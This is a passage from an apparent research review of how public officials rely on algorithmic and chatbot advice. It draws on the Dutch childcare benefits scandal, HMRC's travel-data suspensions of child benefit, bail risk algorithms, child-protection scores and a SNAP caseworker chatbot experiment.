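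In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated one such group wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set her memo aside. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families in a report. But the country's highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, which gave the authority some reason to think it was acting lawfully. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. Palmen later became the minister responsible for redress and signed the February 2026 progress report (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026).

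The Dutch government told parliament that officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation by the end of 2025. Not every applicant was found to be a victim of the scandal. Those who were received at least €30,000 each, and €40,400 on average. Parents whose losses were greater can ask for more, and another 286 did so between 1 April and 1 June 2026. Children, former partners and bereaved relatives have separate schemes. The government aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, and told MPs it did not expect the whole operation to cost more than €11.6 billion.

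The officials who reviewed the scores had more opportunity to rely too heavily on a system's output than anyone in the Robodebt or MiDAS cases. An official who sees a high score and no reasons may easily assume that something is wrong, and then read an incomplete file as confirmation. How often this happened is unknown. A later section describes a survey of Dutch civil servants after the scandal. But it was the authority that gave its reviewers a score without reasons and turned small errors into ruinous debts.

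An explanation might have helped, depending on who received it. If officials had seen a list of the features that raised an applicant's risk score, including "not a Dutch citizen", some might have recognised discrimination and reported it. Others might have thought it a sensible reason for suspicion, particularly if they already associated foreigners with fraud, and followed the score with more confidence. Parents needed to know which document was missing or which payment the authority disputed, which they could not have learned from their risk scores. The regulator examined how the model worked across all applications, which was a better way to find an unlawful rule than looking at one family's file.

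### Child benefit and the missing return flights

In the autumn of 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 families because travel data suggested that they had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a fairly careful trial became a careless programme.

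The Home Office compared benefit records with passenger information that airlines collect before travel, and listed claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the data included journeys people had booked but never made. The matching also used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

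For the 2024 trial, experienced HMRC staff therefore searched existing tax payroll records for signs that claimants were still working in Britain. This check removed 13% of the cases. HMRC suspended payments in the remaining 3,656 and eventually found 61% of those claimants ineligible. This was a better rate than in its other child benefit checks, and HMRC took it as support for suspending payments immediately, even though 39% of the families whose payments it had suspended were entitled to the money.

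Three things changed when HMRC expanded the programme. The experienced staff weren't available, and managers thought the payroll check was too difficult for their temporary replacements, so they moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. A minister said HMRC had left the check out "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). For travel to most European countries, claimants received a form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the trial. The travel data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expanded programme had started.

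The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. Two years later, HMRC wrote to her about the journey she had never made. The one-year limit used in the trial would have excluded her case.

Claimants in Northern Ireland fared worst because many fly out of one part of the island and return through the other, and nobody records when they cross the land border. HMRC investigated 826 people there, of whom 744 were eligible, according to a September letter to MPs from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). The flags were right about 10% of the time in Northern Ireland and about 39% of the time overall.

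Over the whole programme, HMRC had found about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible by 27 July 2026. Both figures are uncertain. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved away. It also treated people who never replied as ineligible. There were 5,600 such cases in January, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Many of those people had presumably left the country, but others may have missed a letter or given up on the form.

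HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, because a member of staff carried out each suspension. But the temporary staff had no payroll check they could use to identify doubtful flags, and HMRC's procedure required them to suspend payments before asking questions. Even a sceptical employee could have done little, so the 14,400 cases were not simply the result of individual over-reliance. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report that even listed "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" as an advantage of suspending payments. As with Robodebt, the agency left recipients to find the errors.

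An explanation of the flag would not have helped the staff either. "This claimant flew out and there is no record of a return flight" would have been a faithful and convincing explanation of why the system flagged a family. But it could not have revealed a cancelled holiday or a ferry crossing, because the system had no data about them. Vincent would have seen immediately that the explanation was false. The staff needed a second source of evidence more than they needed an explanation.

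When HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check at the end of October, it restored 5,327 payments. Running that check first would have spared those families, but only about half of the roughly 18,400 remaining cases would have been ineligible. Stopping payments before hearing from anyone therefore did more damage than omitting the check. HMRC now checks payroll records first and gives people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. It has also added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data.

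Eligible families received their missed payments in full. By April 2026, HMRC had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. HMRC regards the small total as a sign that the harm was limited, but people had to show financial loss or distress to qualify, and many may not have thought a claim was worth more paperwork with the same office.

HMRC estimates that the programme saved about £60 million. Even after the changes, claimants were ineligible in almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed. That share may rise, because eligible people tended to reply sooner in the first round. The travel data justified asking a family questions, but not stopping its income. An official who rejected every flag would have left about 9,300 incorrect claims in payment.

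## What is lost when officials reject correct advice?

When an official rejects advice, the citizen gets roughly the decision she would have got without the system, and that decision is often wrong. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP food assistance, which the states administer. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a national error rate of 43.81% for denying, ending or suspending a household's benefits in fiscal year 2024. State rates ran from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

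*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives 44% as the share of SNAP denials that are incorrect. Some of these were probably ineligible households that were notified improperly, because the USDA Food and Nutrition Service also counts a case as an error if the state sent no notice, sent it at the wrong time or left out required wording. A separate measure, the payment error rate, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). It combines overpayments and underpayments and, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out, leaves out eligible households that a state turned away. States with high payment error rates will soon have to cover part of the cost of benefits, which gives them a reason to correct wrong payments but not wrongful denials.

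Child-protection agencies also miss cases. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) calculated that most California children whom investigators first confirmed as maltreatment victims between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Error rates like these leave room for advice to help, but under-reliance harms citizens only where the advice would have improved on what officials do without it. Magesh and colleagues built a language-model tool that suggested follow-up questions to staff deciding unemployment claims in Colorado. Its questions were much better than those in the historical files, and staff rated it highly. But in a randomised trial on past cases, staff with the tool worked no better or faster than staff without it, so someone who ignored its suggestions would have lost very little.

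### Judges who overrode bail recommendations

Judges who rejected an algorithm's advice on bail would often have done better to follow it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law gave the judges the narrow task of releasing most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) low. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and some details the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

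Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They released defendants in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention, and detained them in 12% of the cases where it recommended release (roughly 3,800). The researchers counted a defendant as detained if he stayed in jail because he couldn't pay the bail the judge had set.

Overrides alone don't show who was right. A judge may simply be more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's threshold. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

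Δ = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if the same share were released by score

If Δ is positive, the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have.

Some defendants whom the rule would release were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court's shift system assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, which meant strict and lenient judges saw similar people. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave them an estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including those in jail. Without this extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. In a more cautious version that extended the line only as far as the most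 lenient actual judge, the share was still at least 87%.

Their main estimate is that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that the judges' choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure has a wide margin of error. In an experiment described in the next section, caseworkers also kept rejecting correct advice as the advice improved.

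The algorithm was not especially good. It recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and an estimated 13.8% of them would have missed court or been rearrested if all had been released. The estimate for all defendants is 14.7%, and the rate among those the judges actually released was 15.9%. The judges' poor results were therefore due more to their own choices than to the quality of the algorithm.

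Angelova and colleagues observe that releasing everyone would have freed about 1,950 more people a year, with a lower misconduct rate among those released than the judges achieved. There would still have been more incidents, because more people would have been released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and about 13.2 of every 100 defendants went on to miss court or face a new arrest. With everyone released, it would have been 14.7. Whether keeping 17 more people out of jail justifies 1.5 more incidents depends on the weight given to each kind of error.

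### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had no more experience on the bench, but were less likely to be former police officers. Their use of information the algorithm lacked set them apart. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the rest gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

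The better judges had more discernment. They also tended to give more equal treatment to white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so the other judges can't claim they gave up accuracy for racial fairness.

Pushing judges to follow algorithmic advice doesn't seem to improve their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

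### A score that helped workers who did not follow it

Grimon and Mills found that officials can benefit from a risk score even though they often disagree with it. In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomised 4,681 children by household, so that the team could see the score for some families and not for others. A child who was reported again stayed in her original group.

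The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether child protection would remove the child to foster care within two years. The likelihood was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The score mostly summarised the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could already look up, and took no account of the new allegation. Workers knew what kind of information went into it but were not told why a particular child's score was high or low. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and were free to ignore it.

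The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. The study therefore avoids the missing outcome data that complicates the bail research. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children in the score group had 21% fewer injury admissions, a reduction of 0.034 per child from an average of 0.166. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), which is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care and those who did not. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index. All six were lower in the score group, though none passes the usual 5% threshold by itself. This is reasonable evidence of a benefit,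 but a second trial could easily find a smaller one.

The evidence on inequality is weaker. Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls had more of this harm than other children. The gaps were 50% to 80% smaller with the score, but these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. (Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of an error in the use of a statistics command.) The score had a clearer effect on who was investigated. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, and with it the rates were comparable. However, only 170 Black children took part in the trial, and some groups in this comparison had only a couple of dozen.

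The tool changed which families teams investigated but not how many. Teams didn't simply follow the score, since they investigated high-scoring children at much the same rate as low-scoring ones, with or without the tool. When teams had seen a score, investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when they hadn't, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Notes from those teams' meetings also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers the job of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

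These teams' later results suggest that they did not under-rely on the score, even if their rate of agreement with it looks low. Among children who scored 20 and whom the team chose not to investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score, but only 0.1 above when it did. With the score, the teams mostly passed over high-scoring children who did not go on to be badly hurt. Grimon and Mills also estimated that, even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, investigating strictly by score would have done no better than the workers who used the score, and would have led the county to investigate more Hispanic and low-income families.

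*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which officials' decisions moved closer to the risk score. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, with no sign of wider racial gaps. Such reports are a less reliable measure of harm than hospital records, because they depend on who happens to be watching the family.

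### Overriding scores that were wrong

Sometimes the score itself is faulty. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-welfare call screeners a similar 1-to-20 score in August 2016. The county later found that a technical fault had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of actual records, so some of the scores screeners saw were wrong. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined what the screeners had done.

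Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one displayed, and only about 30% otherwise. If they had followed the displayed score blindly, the two rates would have been similar. Investigators then judged that more than half of the underestimated families they visited needed services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real differences between the families.

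They were less successful with scores that were too high. Cases at the top of the foster-care scale carried a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to set it aside. Screeners investigated 57% of the cases that had the label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. Some of the mistakenly labelled cases may have warranted investigation because of what the caller said, but the study can't show which ones, because its standard is the corrected score rather than the child's actual safety.

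The screeners could catch errors because they had heard the call and could open the underlying records. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. The researchers suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have looked so complete that screeners stopped checking the records.

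### When disagreement is not a mistake

A score usually covers only part of what an official has to decide. Under Colorado law, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score. Another child may score 20 because of years of earlier reports, even though the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse, or an investigator has visited recently and another visit would add little. A worker who sets the score aside in these cases may still trust it completely as a prediction of foster care. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about Allegheny County.

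Bail is unusual because the law allows judges only one aim, so researchers can fairly measure their decisions against it. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have been pursuing another aim, such as preventing the most serious crimes. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The same test would be much less informative in sentencing, where a judge may properly weigh several aims and the algorithm predicts outcomes relevant to only some of them.

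The officials in these studies also differed in what they knew. Child-protection workers had a new allegation that the algorithm had never processed, and in Colorado they discussed it as a team. Bail judges worked alone from a report that largely repeated the algorithm's inputs. This may be why discretion helped in child protection and mostly did harm in bail, although no study has compared the two directly. If so, an agency has good reason to protect officials' freedom to disagree when they have relevant evidence the system lacks, such as the plasterer's invoices.

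## Can officials tell correct advice from incorrect advice?

The Colorado social workers had information that their risk score left out. A caseworker with a question about benefit rules seldom has such extra information. Unless she looks up the rule, she can check the advice only against what she already knows, and she is most likely to want advice when she doesn't know much.

### An experiment with benefits caseworkers

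In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Between May and July 2025, the caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. They had about four years' experience on average, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools. The questions were hard because they covered mistakes that government eligibility workers often make. Two SNAP auditors confirmed each answer.

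The researchers chose 31 caseworkers at random to answer alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. These suggestions came from answers the researchers had collected from language models in advance. They kept the most helpful correct answer for each question and, for some questions, the most plausible incorrect one, so they could set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

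| Chatbot | Average accuracy of the chatbots | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| 53–73% accurate | 63% | 57% |
| 80–93% accurate | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% accurate | 98% | 76% |

All three groups with a chatbot did better than the caseworkers who worked alone, but worse than they would have done by always following the chatbot. The shortfall grew from about 6 points with the worst chatbots to about 22 with the best. Caseworkers' accuracy levelled off as the chatbots improved, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". It starts at a chatbot accuracy of around 80% and is clearest above 90%. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, compared with 22% for those working alone, but they still turned down about a third of the right answers.

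The plateau arose because caseworkers followed the better chatbots hardly more often than the worse ones. They reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and their actual rate of agreement hardly changed during the test. If a chatbot is always right, someone who follows three-quarters of its advice scores 75%, because every rejected suggestion is a mistake. A caseworker's past rate of agreement was a good predictor of whether she would agree with the next suggestion, so agreement seems to have been mostly a habit that each person brought to the test.

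Afterwards the caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been correct. Their average estimate was 76%, but the estimates had almost no correlation (0.04) with the chatbots' actual accuracy. The design probably lowered this correlation, since more than half of the caseworkers with a chatbot had one that was at least 96% accurate, and the differences among those chatbots were too small to expect anyone to notice. But other caseworkers had chatbots that were wrong on 21 of the 45 questions, and a group that was good at spotting incorrect suggestions should have noticed that many errors.

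Among caseworkers with equally accurate chatbots, those who estimated their chatbot's accuracy ten points higher tended to score about 2.7 points higher. They were not necessarily better judges of the advice. Even the worst chatbot was slightly more accurate than the average caseworker working alone, so people inclined to follow advice tended to score higher. The same inclination would have lowered their scores if the chatbot had been less accurate than they were. Years of experience made no clear difference to the scores.

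### How accurate the advice has to be

Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of incorrect suggestions on the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with incorrect advice. Without suggestions, caseworkers got 38% of these right. Correct suggestions raised this to 73%, and incorrect ones lowered it to 18.5%, slightly worse than random guessing.

Incorrect suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to 30%. Many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right alone. Accuracy had less room to fall on hard questions, where caseworkers followed 68% of the correct suggestions and gave a wrong answer after 87% of the incorrect ones. Some of those wrong answers will have differed from the chatbot's suggestion, but there is little sign here that caseworkers could tell good advice from bad.

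Caseworkers did especially badly on four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances. For example, only older or disabled clients can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income. Caseworkers got 33% of these questions right on their own and only 7% after an incorrect suggestion. Four questions are too few to support a general rule, but a benefits office would have good reason to worry about errors like these, because they involve the details that distinguish one claim from another.

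The break-even formula from earlier, a* = (u − w) / (c − w), gives the accuracy at which advice starts to help. The last column below shows this threshold, calculated from the experiment's results. Gosciak and colleagues do not report these thresholds.

| Questions | Right with no advice (u) | Right after correct advice (c) | Right after incorrect advice (w) | Break-even accuracy (a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
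| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Advice has to be right about four times in five to help caseworkers on easy questions, but only about one time in six to help on hard ones. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time on every kind of question would lower their accuracy on easy questions from 75% to 69% and raise it on hard ones from 22% to 51%.

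The calculation assumes that c and w stay the same as the chatbot improves. This assumption is often doubtful, but it fits this experiment well because the chatbot's overall accuracy had almost no effect on caseworkers' answers once the researchers accounted for whether each suggestion was correct. The calculation also counts every mistake equally. Each threshold applies to the chatbot's accuracy on one kind of question. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time overall probably does better than that on easy questions, so it may be well above the 81% threshold for them.

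The exact thresholds are uncertain, particularly the one for easy questions. That threshold is based on four questions, and the ten-point gain from correct advice on them could be due to chance. If correct advice doesn't help on easy questions, no chatbot is accurate enough to be useful there. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the 31 unaided caseworkers had answered them, so a question counted as easy if those 31 happened to do well on it. This probably pushes the thresholds for easy and hard questions further apart than they should be. More than a third of all the caseworkers failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. Excluding them gives thresholds of 86%, 55% and 16%, so at least the order is fairly stable.

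Government eligibility workers have more training in SNAP than these caseworkers, and both can normally look things up. If training and the ability to look things up make them more accurate without a chatbot, the chatbot has to be better to be worth having. But people who can look things up may also catch more of its mistakes.

Gosciak and colleagues think that correct advice going unused will be the larger problem as chatbots improve, and their results support this if all errors count equally. Their experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that works on public services. That chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. If caseworkers responded to a chatbot that accurate as they did on the 35 questions, about 23 of every 100 answers would be wrong despite correct advice, and about 12 would be wrong after incorrect advice. The two kinds of error would be equally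 common if the chatbot were about 75% accurate.

In the experiment the advice was already on the screen, whereas in an office a caseworker has to ask for it. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report on a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. It was unclear whether the chatbot made their work less burdensome. The experiment's headline result, a 40% improvement in accuracy, is a relative gain measured when caseworkers saw a suggestion for every question. Caseworkers in the pilot who never opened the chatbot could not benefit from its correct answers. Unlike the people in the experiment, those who did use it could check its answers against the policy documents it cited.

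### Does it matter that the advice comes from an algorithm?

The caseworkers may have accepted bad suggestions because they came from a machine, or they might have accepted them from a colleague too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving people the same advice and changing only its supposed source.

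In February 2020, 605 Dutch adults imagined they were on a school board, as lay people in the Netherlands can be, and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed evaluation, while one of her colleagues had a poor one, so participants had to choose between acting on the scores and acting on the evaluations.

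Only 11.5% of participants given the algorithm's scores dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those given the consultants' scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 904 people in March 2020, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, again too close to show a difference. In February 2021 they ran it with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who followed the algorithm (4.8%) less often than the consultants (8.6%).

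The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal weeks before the study. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of government use of algorithms. Among those who said they hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the two sources was small enough to be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal had made civil servants wary of algorithms. This is plausible, although people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

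Comparing algorithmic with human advice is a good way to test whether people give advice more weight when it is labelled as algorithmic. In these experiments they didn't. But the comparison can't show whether people relied on the advice appropriately. If officials accepted 80% of wrong advice whether it came from an algorithm or a consultant, this test would find no automation bias, even though citizens would still be subject to decisions based on wrong advice.

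The study also had no ground truth, since nobody could say which of the imaginary teachers deserved to keep her job. Most participants overruled a score that the researchers had described as 95% accurate and instead followed a paragraph by a personnel officer whose accuracy they knew nothing about. If they believed the 95%, this could easily have been under-reliance on the score.

The experiments also tested only part of what automation bias means. Participants saw the contrary evidence beside the score, so they could not make the mistake of failing to look for it. A caseworker with forty files may never open the one that contradicts the system. Each participant also made only one decision, so no habit of agreement could form. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that usually work.

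### Advice that fits a stereotype

The March 2020 experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype about the person. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed El Amrani and 8.6% dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name.

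This is fairly weak evidence. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test in the direction the researchers predicted (p = 0.042), but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. Of these, 12.9% dismissed El Amrani, compared with 6.2% who dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample was too small to establish that the two sources differed, but the experiment doesn't show much selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

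Ordinary prejudice could also explain the result. El Amrani always had the lowest score, so the study can't show how many participants would have dismissed her if she had scored well. Testing whether people gave the score more weight because of her name would have required a version in which she had a high score.

The pattern was reversed among civil servants, who dismissed El Amrani 5.0% of the time and the teacher with the Dutch name 8.3% of the time. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that members of a survey panel linked to the government may have given the answers they thought they should. Officials working on real files, with no researcher asking about them, may behave differently.

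Selective adherence probably depends on the kind of decision. In the SNAP experiment, changing the client's gender or age in ways that didn't affect the correct answer made no significant difference to caseworkers' accuracy, with or without a chatbot. A stereotype is much less likely to influence an answer about which income counts than a judgement about whether someone is dangerous or dishonest. A later section describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers received advice that agreed or disagreed with their own judgement.

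### Protection from blame

Officials may also follow advice because it protects them if the decision goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence for this in Kentucky bail decisions. Judges there already received a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk score ran from 0 to 24, and high risk began at 14 (Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides?*). Judges therefore received this recommendation for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14, who was almost the same risk.

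The state calculated the scores in the same way before and after the change, so judges learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation. Yet lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to high-risk defendants. If judges had used the algorithm only as a source of information, their decisions should have stayed the same.

Some of this increase arose because the same policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the rest, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants close to the high-risk threshold. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low-risk, but lenient decisions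 still became about 15 percentage points more common once a recommendation supported them.

Albright argues that judges face less blame for a visible mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If a defendant commits a crime after release, people can blame the judge who released him, but a judge who followed a recommendation can share that blame with the people who wrote it. Her results fit this explanation well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges respond only to predictions. But she did not observe what judges feared. They may have treated the recommendation as an instruction from the court system, or as a convenient default when they had only a few minutes for each case.

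The election study described earlier also suggests that blame matters. Angelova and colleagues report that judges who had followed detention advice more often just before an election returned to their normal release decisions soon afterwards. The advice was no more useful in the weeks before the election, but releasing someone against a recommendation to detain would have been harder to defend.

In a benefits office, fear of blame could easily make officials too willing to refuse claims. Audits rarely cover refused claims, so a caseworker who follows a recommendation to refuse is unlikely to be blamed, even if the recommendation is wrong. A recommendation to pay could give her some of the protection that Kentucky's judges had, if her managers accept it as a defence.

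There is also some evidence of selective adherence in Kentucky, in real decisions that could send people to jail. In slides for an earlier version of the study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. This is the pattern the Dutch experiment tested for, but it doesn't prove that race was the reason, because the judges may have had other information about those defendants.

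### What people know about the system

Officials might rely on a system more sensibly if they knew how well it had been tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had attended university. For each of ten aircraft, participants decided whether it was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. For some aircraft, they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and for others that these were still under way.

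Cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the public did. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it wasn't, but this description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets. The two groups had nearly the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI, so their stated trust did not predict how differently they behaved.

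Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better-calibrated trust. But the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice round, compared with 52% for the public. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025.

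The researchers also decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so an adviser with extensive testing was no more likely to be right than one without. Outside the experiment, it makes sense to give more weight to a thoroughly tested system, but testing doesn't show an official which of its answers are wrong.

Among the influences on reliance other than accuracy, the effect of an explicit recommendation has the strongest evidence, because Albright observed it in real bail decisions. Protection from blame is a likely but unproven reason for this effect. The evidence that people have a settled habit of agreeing or disagreeing is also good, but it comes from a test in which no client's benefits were at stake. The effects of a public scandal and of information about testing are plausible but less certain, and the Dutch evidence for selective adherence is weaker still. Any of these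 influences could change how often officials agree with a system without making them better at spotting its mistakes, so a rise in agreement doesn't show that an agency's staff are using the advice well.

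## How can trust and reliance be measured?

An agency can find out how well its staff use an AI system by asking them about it or by comparing their decisions with the system's advice. Researchers usually do both. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers recorded people's decisions and also asked for their opinions, such as how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt.

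### The most common trust questionnaire

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire on trust in automated machines that researchers now use more often than any other to measure trust in AI. They grouped words that people associated with trusting a machine, then drew 12 statements from two of the groups. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

Five statements express distrust: the system misleads people, it acts underhandedly, its aims or outputs are suspicious, one should be wary of it, and it will do harm. The other seven express trust and cover confidence in the system, its security, integrity, dependability and reliability, whether the person can trust it, and how familiar she is with it. Jian and colleagues found that people who scored high on the trust statements scored low on the distrust statements, and so treated trust and distrust as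 opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the ratings for distrust, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 ratings.

Researchers often adapt the questionnaire for AI just by replacing "the system" with "the AI". In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) counted at least 100 reports that had used the original wording, and found that the questionnaire itself skewed answers towards positive ratings. An agency that surveys its caseworkers once and gets an average of 5 out of 7 therefore can't be sure that they trust the system that much. Comparing two groups who answered the same questions is safer, as long as the skew affects both about equally.

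Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, checked whether the 12 statements measure a single attitude when people apply them to AI. In the study, 1,485 people in the United States each watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. For each person, one system worked well and the other failed badly. The failing chatbot described the sky as brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

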